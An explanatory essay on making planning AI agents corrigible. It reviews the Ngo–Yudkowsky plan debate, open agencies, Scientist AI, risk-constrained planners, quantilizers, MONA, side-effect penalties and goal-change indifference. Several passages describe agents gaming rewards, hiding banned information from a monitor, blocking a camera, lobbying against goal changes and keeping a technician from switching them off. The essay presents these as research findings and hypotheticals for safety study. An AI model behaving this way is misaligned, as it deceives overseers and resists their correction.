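If facts about the world make deception useful, then a system that only writes plans for people to carry out may be dangerous too. The question became prominent after an online conversation in September 2021 between two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter (2022), Yudkowsky argued that an AI powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe has to produce plans that change the world on a large scale, and that the simplest way to get such plans is from a system that reasons about consequences.

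*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a 2022 LessWrong post by Raemon, gives the clearest version of the claim about plans. It reconstructs a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth in which the two imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth argues that most plans near the top involve gaining resources and power, and that most ways of doing so conflict with what people value, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them. A person who carries out the top plan may therefore cause a disaster, even though nothing on the list acts or has goals.

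The natural safeguard is to read the plans before using them. If half of the workable plans are acceptable, a reviewer has to read two on average to find an acceptable one, but if only one in a million is, the average rises to a million. The reviewer also has to be able to recognise an acceptable plan.

Richard Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis (an unsolved problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it is clearly wrong about chess and quite possibly right about the galaxy, so we can't tell from its structure where the danger begins. A commenter proposed that the danger depends on how difficult the task is and how closely it is tied to the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of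 difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. He hopes that the first systems able to do groundbreaking science will be much worse at taking over the world than at science.

Ngo's reply seems to me stronger on where to draw the line, but it does not refute the basic point about plans.

This question is easier to settle for a particular planning agent, because its builder decides how closely the agent is connected to the world. A chess program's states contain only pieces on a board, so no plan in its tree involves a person. A planning agent also considers only the plans its proposer suggests, not every possible plan, so the share of harmful plans depends on what the proposer learned to suggest.

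### Was the evaluator ever harmless?

One possible objection to the cleaning-robot example is that it doesn't show that harmless parts can make a dangerous planner, because the evaluator was faulty. It gave 0.9 to a kitchen full of toxic gas, which isn't how its makers would want it to score that state. The same objection applies to part of Max H's argument, since a bad evaluator is one of the four changes on the list. Max H also accepts that an agent with weak parts and a well-chosen evaluator does useful work safely.

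Much of this dispute is about what "harmless" means. An evaluator that scored every possible state correctly would reject the gas if the world model predicted it, but makers can vouch only for the states they tested. The robot's evaluator would work well for grading human cleaners, who know not to mix the products. It became dangerous when someone connected it to a search that could use both tanks.

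The objection is weaker when the danger appears after an upgrade to the world model. In the example with the ten-step plan, the evaluator gave the harmful outcome 100 points all along, but this had no effect while the agent couldn't reliably reach that outcome. A tester could have found the fault only by guessing which outcomes a better model would let the agent reach. The fault is therefore in the evaluator, but knowing this gives the builder little help in finding it before the upgrade.

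### Does the proposer already do the planning?

Max H expects the proposer to do most of the planning and grants that it may even need a rough world model of its own. A critic can conclude that the proposer already contains a planner, so the sketch does not build one from harmless parts.

A simple calculation supports the critic. A proposer that keeps three of 30 actions at each state leaves 59,049 ten-step plans out of about 590 trillion. A computer that checked a million plans per second would need nearly 19 years to check them all. Max H notes that a simple proposer would be enough if the agent had unlimited time and a perfect model, but no real agent has either. In practice, much of the foresight has to come from what the proposer has learned about which actions are promising. Such planning can also happen inside a network, even if nobody programmed a search into it.

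Max H replies that a proposer needn't pursue anything, since a person can list plans without intending to carry them out, and a language model can produce such a list on request. This is a reasonable defence of calling the proposer harmless on its own. But it also means that the proposer can plan before anyone builds the agent, and a builder can discover this by asking it for complete plans and reading them.

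Reading the proposer's shortlists won't catch every danger, because deeper in the tree it suggests one action at a time, and each shortlist may look ordinary. For example, ammonia is a sensible suggestion for a greasy floor, but it is dangerous if there is already bleach on the floor.

### How far away are dangerous plans?

Max H recognises that many people expect engineered organisms or large-scale manipulation to require abilities far beyond a human's, and suggests that this expectation may be the real source of the disagreement. If the search can't reach any catastrophic plan, the conclusion could be wrong even if the rest of the argument is sound.

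Long plans are hard to find by prediction alone. At 97% accuracy per step, the model that got ten steps right 74% of the time gets 100 steps right only 5% of the time. It would need 99.3% accuracy per step to get all 100 right about half the time. Inventing a new technology probably takes many steps whose results nobody can predict, so the agent would have to run experiments along the way. Experiments take time and equipment, and they give people a chance to notice what the agent is doing.

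This calculation depends on what counts as a step. "Hire a laboratory to make this" is one step in a plan, though other people take thousands of smaller steps to carry it out. An agent that replans after each observation doesn't need to foresee the whole route, and some harmful plans are short, such as sending a fraudulent email or deleting a backup. Max H's premise is therefore more plausible for harm done through computers than for harm done through new physical technologies, so the argument supports worrying about the first kind sooner.

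### The case for separate parts

Eric Drexler draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of design. In *The Open Agency Model*, he proposes that people divide a large task among different AI systems. Some generate many alternative plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out limited pieces of the chosen plan on a schedule and within a budget. Separate systems monitor the results and help people revise the plan. Drexler calls this arrangement an *open agency*, in contrast to a single agent that plans and acts in private.

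Separation could make several problems easier to solve. A person can change the goal by changing the prompt, without having to overcome an agent that defends the old one. The system that writes a plan has to express it in a form that other systems can use, so people may be able to read it too, and they can reject a plan that is poorly explained. A system with a fixed budget and a deadline has less opportunity to gather power. Drexler also points out that an open agency is defined by its roles, and very capable models could fill any of them. He recommends it for tasks like building a factory or developing a drug, and accepts that a single agent may be fine for driving a car.

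In the kitchen, one system might propose both products, and a critic with a knowledge of chemistry would have a good chance of rejecting the plan before any robot moved. Several critics are better than one only if they make different mistakes. If three independent critics each miss 20% of harmful plans, only 0.8% of harmful plans get past all three. If the critics share a blind spot that covers 15% of harmful plans, at least 15% get past them all, however many there are.

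The 0.8% figure is a fair estimate if the critics review a few finished plans. But if the search receives their verdicts and keeps trying until they approve a plan, it will find their mistakes. Even the three independent critics would approve, on average, eight out of 1,000 harmful plans.

A commenter objected that combining mostly aligned agents doesn't keep the whole system aligned, because the agents may all push for larger budgets, for example. Another replied that the agents would be under pressure not to deceive, because every output is logged and people will stop using any model they catch deceiving them. This commenter estimated that the extra checking would require 10 to 20 times as much computing. The first commenter had already assumed that no individual agent would lie, so the reply doesn't answer the objection. A further comment on *The Open Agency Model* points out that corporations,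 totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, and that their goals can be notoriously hard to change. It concludes that people need to analyse each architecture in detail, which seems right.

Critics may stop being independent if they can exchange messages with the system that writes the plans, so a builder should check that the systems are separate in practice before relying on the 0.8% figure.

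Soares doubts that dividing the work will help, for a different reason. He expects that either the separate services will be too weak for the hardest tasks, or one of them will have so much general intelligence that aligning it will pose the whole alignment problem again. The second possibility resembles the objection that Max H's proposer was already a planner.

Drexler and Max H disagree more about what people will do with the parts than about the parts themselves. Max H's code passes actions straight from the search to the browser, while Drexler puts critics, budgets and people in between. If Drexler's design works, powerful parts can be joined safely. But someone else could still join the same parts directly, which would be quicker and cheaper. Drexler himself says that dangerous agents may still emerge, and that preventing this may take a degree of human coordination that is hard to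 achieve.

### A world model that only answers questions

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would rather build AI without the machinery for taking actions. In their proposed *Scientist AI*, a world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent their uncertainty explicitly, so the system can give a probability instead of a single confident answer. Its developers would train it to explain what people say and do, not to imitate or please them.

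Bengio and colleagues argue that understanding the world is inherently safer than acting in it, but they don't assume that a system built only to understand will stay passive. To reduce the risk that it develops goals, they suggest training it with an objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the real world, and asking it about hypothetical situations that its answers can't influence.

The Scientist AI is also meant for scientific research and for building more advanced AI safely, but its use as a guardrail bears most directly on planners. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of various harms, and the agent may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. If its model includes the air, it would allow the bleach and then refuse the ammonia, because it would judge the second action in a kitchen where the bleach is already present.

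A limit on the risk of each action still has to account for the number of actions. If every action carries a 1% risk and the risks are independent, an agent that takes 100 actions has a 63% chance of doing harm at least once. Keeping the total risk near 1% requires a limit of about 0.01% per action, and the risk estimates have to be accurate at that level.

Max H's argument also applies to this proposal, because a trustworthy model that predicts the results of actions is the part a planner lacks. Someone could ask it about thousands of possible actions, score the predicted results and carry out the best action. That person would be supplying the evaluator and the search, and the measures that keep the Scientist AI passive would not restrain them. Bengio and colleagues' case is strongest where the developers also control who can ask the model questions and how many they can ask.

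### Parts without goals

A related idea is to build on systems that have no preferences about the world. *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* calls a system *goal agnostic* if a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerous optimiser that resists correction, and if nobody can accurately describe the system as wanting the world to be a certain way regardless of its input. The main example is a language model that continues whatever text it receives. It can play a character who wants to win at chess, but it has no reason to pursue the win once the text calls for something else.

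The second condition isn't enough by itself. The *FAQ* describes a machine with a switch that selects between InertBot, which does nothing, and DevilBot, which tries to cause the worst possible outcome. The machine has no fixed preference about the world, but it is obviously dangerous. A language model is safer because its "switch" is the whole text of the prompt. In the *FAQ*'s illustration, this switch has 10^500 positions, and only one produces DevilBot. A person or a search algorithm could still look for that position.

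Max H suggested in the comments that the tree-search sketch might count as goal agnostic if it leaves the evaluator for the user to fill in. The programmer could then halt it at any time, and no part of it would prefer otherwise. That may be true, but the warehouse cart blocked a doorway to stay on even though none of its parts had a preference about being on. Once the user supplies an evaluator, the search can favour plans that prevent a halt. In the *FAQ*'s comments, its author accepts that whatever people build on a goal-agnostic foundation will almost certainly have goals, even if the machinery running it does not.

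Max H added that such a system might lose control of itself. It could be far better than people at inventing technology but only slightly better at checking for side effects. With no goals of its own, it would have no reason to check more carefully than people asked it to. The result might be a disaster that no person or part of the system would have wanted.

The *FAQ* is more hopeful about what people will choose to build. It argues that a powerful optimiser with a badly specified goal is both dangerous and useless to its owner, so people who build one should see poor results early and switch to something easier to direct. A commenter gave the counterexample of a trading company whose agent discovers insider trading. If the agent hides its tracks, the company profits at other people's expense and has no reason to stop. The *FAQ*'s author expects visible failures and legal liability to make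 companies more careful, but doesn't think this is guaranteed, and puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30%, at least three-quarters of it from misuse.

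## Restricting what the planner may choose or carry out

A builder who can't be sure that the parts will combine safely can still restrict the agent they form. Some restrictions remove actions or plans from the search, and others change how the program picks a plan or what it does afterwards. All of them also rule out some good plans, so a builder has to consider how much each restriction limits the agent's abilities and how that restriction could fail.

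### Fewer actions and shorter plans

The simplest restriction is to give the planner fewer actions, for example by not letting the warehouse cart move pallets. The builder can forbid certain actions or permit only those on a list. Permitting only listed actions is safer, because it excludes any action that nobody thought about.

A rule that forbids an action has to apply at every state in the search tree and again in the code that executes actions. If only that code enforces the rule, the search keeps choosing plans that depend on a forbidden step, and the agent gets stuck partway through them.

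How much protection a restricted list of actions gives depends on how much each action can do. Moving forward one metre is a narrow action, but typing text into a terminal lets an agent write and run any program, so it can probably reproduce most of what the builder removed. A web agent that may open pages but not submit forms can still send out information in the addresses it opens, and one that can write emails can ask a person to do what it can't. For agents like these, a list of allowed actions short enough to be safe may exclude most of the work their owners want done.

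A builder can also limit how many steps ahead the search looks. But nobody knows at what depth dangerous plans begin, and they may be shorter than the plan the builder wants. Deleting a company's backups can take one command, while finding and fixing a fault in its software takes dozens of steps, so no depth limit allows the repair and excludes the deletion. Limits on computing time or on the number of plans examined have the same problem. A depth limit also gives little protection if a value function estimates what happens later, or if harm builds up over several rounds of planning, as in the kitchen example with bleach and ammonia.

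A short horizon can make an agent more dangerous. If the cart needs three seconds to stop but predicts only two seconds ahead, it will predict some collisions too late to avoid them. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) tested a planner that used the true simulator as its world model, so its predictions were perfect. It still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, which they attributed to a limited horizon with no estimate of the harm beyond it.

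### Limits on predicted risk

A program can estimate the risk of each action during the search instead of banning actions in advance. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues) does this in a Monte Carlo tree search. The builder defines what counts as a failure, such as a collision, and sets an acceptable probability of failure, Δ₀. The neural network that supplies priors and values also estimates the probability that the agent will fail at some point from a given state onwards. It learns this from practice runs in which the program labels each step by whether a failure followed.

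If an action carries an immediate failure risk p and the network estimates a later risk p′, the total risk is p + (1 − p)p′. For example, a 2% immediate risk and a 5% later risk give a total of 6.9%. The full formula can also discount the later risk. The search averages these totals over its visits to an action, just as it averages values. It then takes the action with the highest selection score among those whose risk is within the limit.

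With a fixed limit, the search may find that every action is too risky. ConstrainedZero therefore gives each state its own threshold, which starts at the target risk, Δ₀, and changes during the search. When the latest action's risk is above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ₀), where η sets the size of the adjustments. Otherwise it falls by ηΔ₀. With a target of 1% and η at 0.1, one risky action raises the threshold by 9.9 percentage points, and it takes 99 safe ones to reverse that. The program also keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest risks it has estimated at that state, so at least one action is always allowed.

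Moss and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks: stopping at a target when the agent is unsure of its position, avoiding aircraft collisions, and injecting carbon dioxide underground while avoiding leaks.

| Task | Target failure rate | Failures, adaptive limit | Failures, fixed limit | Score, adaptive limit | Score, fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a target | 1% | 1% | 66% | 13.07 | 27.47 |
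| Aircraft | 1% | 0% | 3% | −0.74 | −1.00 |
| Carbon storage | 5% | 5% | 69% | 2.62 | 6.18 |

Surprisingly, the stricter rule led to more failures. Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed limit does not adjust to how the agent's actions turn out. Another likely reason is that their formula gives every action above the limit a score of zero, so when all the actions are above it, the search does not favor the safest one.

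The adaptive results are good, but each comes from only 100 runs. One failure in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7% at the 95% confidence level. The agents also planned with a simulator that the researchers supplied, so the tests don't show what happens when a learned world model is wrong. The method also guarantees that some action always passes, so if every option carries a 30% risk, the limit rises to at least 30% and the agent acts anyway. That is reasonable for an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air, but the builder of a cart should make it stop and call someone when the limit rises far above the target.

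SafeDreamer limits the predicted safety cost of action sequences, which its planner samples whole with the cross-entropy method. Its world model predicts a cost for each state, and the planner scales each sequence's total up to a full episode, so a cost of 0.1 over ten steps becomes 10 over 1,000 steps. If enough sequences fall below the limit, the planner ranks those by reward and discards the others. If too few do, it ignores reward and ranks all the sequences by predicted cost, lowest first. ConstrainedZero instead loosens its limit when safe plans are scarce.

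Huang and colleagues report 94.3% lower costs than an earlier method at a similar reward, but the version that achieved this trains a policy inside the world model and doesn't search when it acts. A version that does search earned more reward among moving obstacles. In another task, the versions that search had difficulty finding a faster way to push a box, in which the robot wedges its head into a gap.

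A strict safety limit can greatly reduce the reward a planner earns. Latyshev and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with their own planner and with TD-MPC2, which has no safety limit. The table gives the reward in each task, with the safety cost in brackets.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | Latyshev and colleagues' planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, fewer obstacles | 27.5 (52.3) | 12.0 (10.3) | 26.9 (1.5) |
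| Reach a goal, more obstacles | 27.4 (179.0) | 5.2 (0) | 13.7 (4.8) |
| Press buttons among moving obstacles | 33.4 (103.3) | 0.1 (0.3) | 10.0 (5.4) |
| Reach a goal with a car-like robot | 34.8 (51.2) | 6.6 (0) | 31.3 (1.0) |

These figures come from a rival group, so SafeDreamer might have got better results if its own developers had run it. The loss of ability also varies greatly between tasks, even for the same planner. In the table, Latyshev and colleagues' planner earned 98% of TD-MPC2's reward in the first task and 30% in the third.

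They also found that a fixed limit is hard to set. When the limit was too low, the agent explored so little that it hardly learned, but raising it made violations increase steeply. A limit can also be much looser than it looks, since one violation per three-step plan allows about 70 in an episode of 200 steps. Their planner instead compares each plan with those that a separately trained safe policy suggests. It keeps a plan only if its predicted reward is at least the average for those suggestions and its predicted cost is no higher than their average, so the limit tightens as the policy gets safer.

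All these methods search for plans whose estimated harm is low enough, so they tend to find plans whose harm the model underestimates. Suppose the cart considers 1,000 plans, of which ten are safe. The risk estimate passes all ten, but also passes 2% of the 990 dangerous ones, or about 20. Two-thirds of the plans that pass are then dangerous, and if dangerous plans also tend to be faster, the search will probably choose one. LeCun's guardrails would have the same weakness wherever they rely on learned predictions.

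A more pessimistic risk estimate helps only up to a point. Latyshev and colleagues tried several ways of combining five cost estimates when training the agent. Using the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations and using the highest made the agent perform worse, so they settled on the average.

### Choosing at random among good plans

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, draws many plans from a source of ordinary plans, such as a proposer trained on what people do. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q, without needing to recognise harm. With q at 0.01 and 10,000 draws, it picks one of the top 100.

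This limits the damage that a bad evaluator can do. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is harmful, and the evaluator wrongly ranks every harmful plan at the very top. All the harmful plans then fall within the best 1%, where they are 100 times as common as before, or one in 10,000. They can't be more common than that, because the source didn't produce any more of them. In general:

expected harm of the chosen plan ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary plan

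An ordinary search that picks the highest-scoring of a million sampled plans would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one harmful plan, and would then choose it.

Choosing a random plan from the top-scoring 1%, instead of the highest-scoring one, reduces performance moderately when very large errors are rare. In the earlier example, where true values and errors had the same normal distribution, the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans had an average true value of 2.7. A random plan from the top 1% averaged 1.9, about 70% as much.

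The bound is useless if ordinary plans aren't safe enough. If one in 100 is harmful, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 might choose a harmful plan every time. The bound also covers only one decision, and the risk adds up over many, as it does with any limit on single actions. It weakens even faster if the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately, because the factors multiply. After three steps with q at 0.01, the factor is a million, which cancels out the original one-in-a-million chance of harm. The program should therefore draw and rank whole plans.

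Someone also has to know how often ordinary plans do harm. Confirming that the rate is no higher than one in a million takes about three million examples, all harmless. Human plans may also be safe partly because people stop when they see something going wrong.

The same inequality limits how often the agent succeeds at unusual tasks. If one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 finds such a plan at most once in 10,000 attempts. The design is therefore poorly suited to inventing something new, though it works well for doing familiar work somewhat better than usual.

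### Approving each step in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a method meant to stop agents from learning harmful plans that no overseer can recognise. An ordinary agent learns to maximise the reward for the present step plus all later rewards. A MONA agent learns to maximise the present reward plus an *approval* score, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what the step leads to.

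MONA is a method for training policies, but a planner could use the same idea by looking one step ahead and replacing its value function with an overseer's approval. A value function learns from results, so it may come to favour a strange step merely because high scores followed it. With approval, a step scores well only if the overseer can understand its purpose.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code, though it received the same feedback on each step.

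In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor rarely penalised these summaries. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.

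The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Agents trained with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that they could push both into the hole. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended, provided the approval was accurate enough. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

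The protection works only if approval doesn't depend on results. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the loan decision, and they approved the summary if the decision was right. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality in ways that influenced the copy.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It also has a reason to make its current step look better to the overseer than it is. A planner that searches thousands of possible steps for the one with the highest approval will tend to find steps that the overseer rates too highly. For example, an overseer who knows no chemistry would approve the ammonia.

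MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. They think this drawback is too great for today's systems and intend MONA for much more capable ones.

### Penalties for side effects

A builder can also subtract points for damage unrelated to the task. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) mentions the standard example, a penalty for breaking a vase. The penalty works if a sensor can detect a broken vase and someone thought beforehand to include vases.

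A more general penalty would cover damage that nobody has listed. Max H suggests measuring the distance between the present state and the predicted one, and blocking any action for which that distance exceeds a limit. But this distance needn't reflect what people care about. Deleting somebody's thesis may change the model's state far less than opening the warehouse shutters, which changes almost every pixel in the cart's view. The world also changes by itself, so it is fairer to compare the predicted state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

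Turner and two colleagues tested a different measure in small grid worlds. They gave the agent a set of other goals, which can be random, and penalised actions that changed how well it could achieve them. Breaking something useful lowers these abilities, and gaining power raises them. Suppose the cart has three such goals and could score 2 on each if it lets the technician switch it off, or 25 on each if it blocks the doorway. Blocking changes its abilities by 3 × 23 = 69 points in total. With a weight of 0.5 on this change, the penalty is 34.5, more than the 23 extra boxes are worth, so the cart lets her in. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty is only 6.9, and the cart blocks the doorway.

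The builder therefore has to choose the penalty's weight carefully. If it is too high, the cart may avoid charging its battery, because a full battery makes it better at nearly everything. The penalty also depends on the world model, so it can't prevent damage that the model doesn't predict.

### Max H's attempt to make the four-part agent corrigible

After sketching the four-part agent, Max H tried to make it corrigible by applying a list of principles by Eliezer Yudkowsky. One is to give the agent only limited tasks, starting with easy ones whose answers people can check.

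Max H would then replace the evaluator with the simplest function that is adequate for the task, and prove that its scores have an upper and a lower bound. Most states should either pass or fail, and many should pass. This removes the reward for going to extremes, because a plan that just passes scores as well as any other. But it works only for tasks that someone can define precisely in advance.

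The search would also have to find several clearly different plans that pass, and choose among them at random before carrying out any action. This resembles a quantilizer but lacks its guarantee, because the candidates come from a search for high scores rather than from a source of ordinary plans. If the search finds five plans and four involve taking the neighbour's car, the agent takes the car 80% of the time. Requiring variety may also make the search look for stranger plans. Delaying action until a plan is chosen is probably the bigger improvement, since the original program carried out actions on every branch as it searched.

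Before acting, the agent would also predict what happens if it carries out the plan so far and then stops for good. If the evaluator gives any of several later states an unacceptable score, the program halts the whole search. This would catch a plan that leaves a machine running with nobody to turn it off, or a cart parked across a fire exit. But the check favours plans that carry on without the agent. A plan that copies the agent to another computer, or pays someone to finish the job, might pass easily, though it is much harder to stop.

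Max H would let operators take part in the search. At any state, the agent could ask them for advice, and the search of other branches would pause until they answered. Operators would also check some of the evaluator's scores, at random or at important points in the tree, and could correct a score or stop the search.

People are slow compared with a search, though. If someone spent a minute on each of the 800 states that MuZero adds for one board-game move, a single decision would take more than 13 hours. Checking 1% of them at random takes eight minutes but leaves a 99% chance of missing any particular dangerous state. It would be better to have people check every state along the plan the search selects, which might contain only ten states. Max H also suggests giving a higher score to states reached with the operators' help. That seems risky, because the search could then raise a plan's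 score by including questions designed to get a yes.

Max H leaves several principles as exercises for the reader, including short-sightedness and the ability to shut the agent down, and admits that the post's ideas for limiting side effects don't really solve the problem. The post also assumes, as the original sketch did, that no part of the agent has aims of its own.

Max H concludes that corrigibility might be straightforward to add but would make the agent much less capable, and calls this loss a "corrigibility tax". The post includes no measurements. The experiments above tested limits on specific harms, not corrigibility as a whole, but they suggest that the loss is small when a safe plan is nearly as good as the best plan, as in Latyshev and colleagues' first task, and large when hazards are everywhere. Some of the apparent loss may also not be real. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming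 experiment, the restricted agent scored lower on its own measure because it had stopped cheating on it.

Max H's claim is most convincing for the tasks that would make such an agent most valuable. Inventing something new requires unfamiliar plans, which cautious critics reject and operators find hardest to judge. The restrictions are also only a few additions to the code that joins the agent's parts. Anyone who has the parts can leave the restrictions out, and is more likely to be tempted if they greatly reduce the agent's performance.

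### Making the agent indifferent to a new goal

Holtman's proposal adds a way for people to correct the agent without giving it a reason to interfere. Authorised people can upload a new goal through a special terminal at any time, including a goal of switching off. Normally an agent would care about this, because a change of goal changes how much it can expect to score. Holtman adds a balancing term at the moment of the change:

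V_old(s) − V_new(s)

V_old is the total score the agent could expect from state s under the old goal, and V_new is the same for the new one. Suppose the agent expects 100 points under its old goal and 40 under the new one. The balancing term gives it the missing 60, so it expects 100 whether or not its goal changes and gains nothing by delaying or hurrying the change.

Holtman tested this in a simulated car factory. At first, a petrol car is worth 2 points and an electric car 1. After the sixth step, people upload a new goal that gives −2 for a petrol car. At each step, the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby against the change. Each act of lobbying delays the change by L steps. With the balancing term, the agent never lobbied. Without it, the agent lobbied in every simulation where L was at least 0.2, and when L was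 at least 2, the change never happened.

The balancing term worked less well in a second simulation, where people attack the petrol machinery if they see the factory ignoring its new goal. The agent with the term lobbied when L was between 0.4 and 0.8. The program calculates V_old from a hypothetical future in which the agent ignores the change and the attack soon follows. Delaying the change also delays this hypothetical attack, which slightly raises the total value. The lobbying stopped when L was 1 or higher, because the agent in the hypothetical future could itself hold off the attack.

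The method suits a planning agent well. Holtman proves that the indifference still holds, within the agent's own model, when the agent learns that model and plans only a limited number of steps ahead. It holds from the moment the agent starts running, because it comes from the scoring formula and doesn't depend on accurate predictions. By contrast, a penalty for broken vases does little until the agent has learned what breaks them.

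Holtman also proves that the agent always acts as though its current goal will never change. Everitt and colleagues built the same blind spot into their agent on the grid of rocks and diamonds. Holtman adds, without proof, that a learning agent would behave the same way if its model predicted no change of goal. If so, a builder can get the benefit without calculating the balancing term.

Holtman calls the drawback "bureaucratic blindness". In one simulation, just before the change, the agent stops production to build extra petrol machinery that it never uses. In another, it neglects to maintain its electric machinery, which breaks down and leaves the agent unable to pursue its new goal. Holtman corrects this with a penalty of 10,000 points whenever the agent's ability to build electric cars falls too low. The penalty protects only the abilities that someone lists. A broader list would keep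 the agent more flexible but take more resources away from its present task.

The indifference covers only the signal from the terminal, so an agent that needs spare parts might take the terminal apart. It might also build other agents that have no terminal, a problem Holtman considers largely unsolved. If the technician cuts the cart's power by hand instead of sending a signal, no balancing term makes up for the lost deliveries, so the cart still has a reason to block the doorway.

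### Ignoring how long the agent will run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed an approach that applies however an agent might be shut down. The agent has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between a shorter run and a longer one. In 2025 Thornley argued that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how its actions affect its chances of running for longer.

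A planner could do this by scoring each plan for every possible running time, then averaging the scores with weights that its actions can't change. As before, the cart delivers a box every five minutes and needs five minutes to block the doorway.

| Plan | Boxes if it runs for 10 minutes | Boxes if it runs for 130 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Let the technician in | 2 | 26 |
| Block the doorway | 1 | 25 |

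If the cart blocks the doorway, it delivers one fewer box in both columns, so it lets her in whatever the weights are. An ordinary planner would compare the 2 boxes from letting her in with the 25 from blocking her, because it takes into account that blocking makes the longer run possible. The new rule removes that advantage but still lets the cart plan its deliveries over the full 130 minutes, so it reduces the cart's ability less than a short horizon would.

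The method needs a more capable world model, one that can predict what would happen if the cart let the technician in and still kept running for two hours. Training data may contain few such cases. An agent that ignores its chances of being switched off also has no reason to preserve those chances. If leaving a pallet in the doorway saved the cart ten seconds, it would leave the pallet there, unintentionally keeping the technician out.

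## Testing the assembled planner and proving limits on it

After testing each part and adding restrictions, a builder still has to find out how the finished agent behaves. This takes a *closed-loop test*, in which the whole agent acts, observes the results and plans again. The mopping robot's parts all passed their own tests, and only a run of the complete robot in a kitchen where someone measured the air would have revealed the toxic gas.

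### Running the whole agent

Wang and colleagues recommend testing first on recorded situations and in a simulator, then at a restricted site with clear rules for when people take over. The builder counts collisions, near misses, rule violations and interventions separately because they differ in cause and severity. The builder needs to define a near miss beforehand, for example as passing within half a metre of a person. Each count also needs a denominator, since two near misses in ten trips are much worse than two in a million. The builder should also record completed work, because a cart could avoid collisions by stopping whenever it is unsure and never complete a delivery.

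Testing requires an *oracle*, Wang and colleagues' term for whatever decides whether a run was safe. It may be a sensor, a simulator, a set of written rules or a person. An oracle can miss the same hazards the agent misses. For example, if the simulated kitchen doesn't model air, the mopping robot will pass the test there no matter how many times the builder runs it.

As in tests of the world model, the builder has to stage rare hazards. Suppose a worker steps out from behind the shelf on one trip in 1,000. The builder stages this 500 times with a dummy, and the cart hits the dummy ten times, or in 2% of the runs. That implies about one collision in 50,000 ordinary trips, but this figure is only as reliable as the estimate that workers step out once in 1,000 trips.

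Closed-loop runs also expose timing failures. Suppose the cart moves at two metres per second and needs 1.2 metres to brake, and a worker appears three metres ahead. If the safety monitor takes one second to raise the alarm, the cart needs 3.2 metres to stop and hits her. A separate test of the monitor's accuracy would count that alarm as a correct detection.

### Varying the search budget and horizon

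The builder can also measure harm in the runs that compare predicted and achieved scores at several search budgets, and should vary the horizon along with the budget. Suppose the cart normally uses 100 simulations and a ten-minute horizon. This table uses invented numbers to show how many runs out of 200 have the cart blocking the doorway to keep the technician out.

| Horizon | 100 simulations | 1,000 simulations | 10,000 simulations |
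|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 minutes | 0 | 3 | 41 |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 12 | 88 |

The cart blocks the doorway only if its planning horizon is long enough for blocking to be worthwhile and its search budget is large enough to find the right moves. A builder who raised only one of these from its normal setting would never see the cart block the doorway.

The test should go well beyond the settings planned for normal use, because an agent with a fixed thinking time searches more when someone installs a faster computer. The results don't guarantee anything about settings larger than those tested, because an agent's choice can change abruptly, as it did in an earlier example when the world model's accuracy rose from 89% to 90% per step.

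The simulator's clock also has to keep running while the agent plans, because pausing it would make long searches look safer than they are. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each action, and a person can walk about 20 metres in that time.

### Retesting after a change

Replacing one part can invalidate test results for the unchanged parts. For example, a new world model may make larger errors than the safety margins allow for. Three versions of each of Max H's four parts make 81 possible agents, and a test of one does not cover the other 80. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the complete set of versions, including the monitor's thresholds and the controller, as the system under test.

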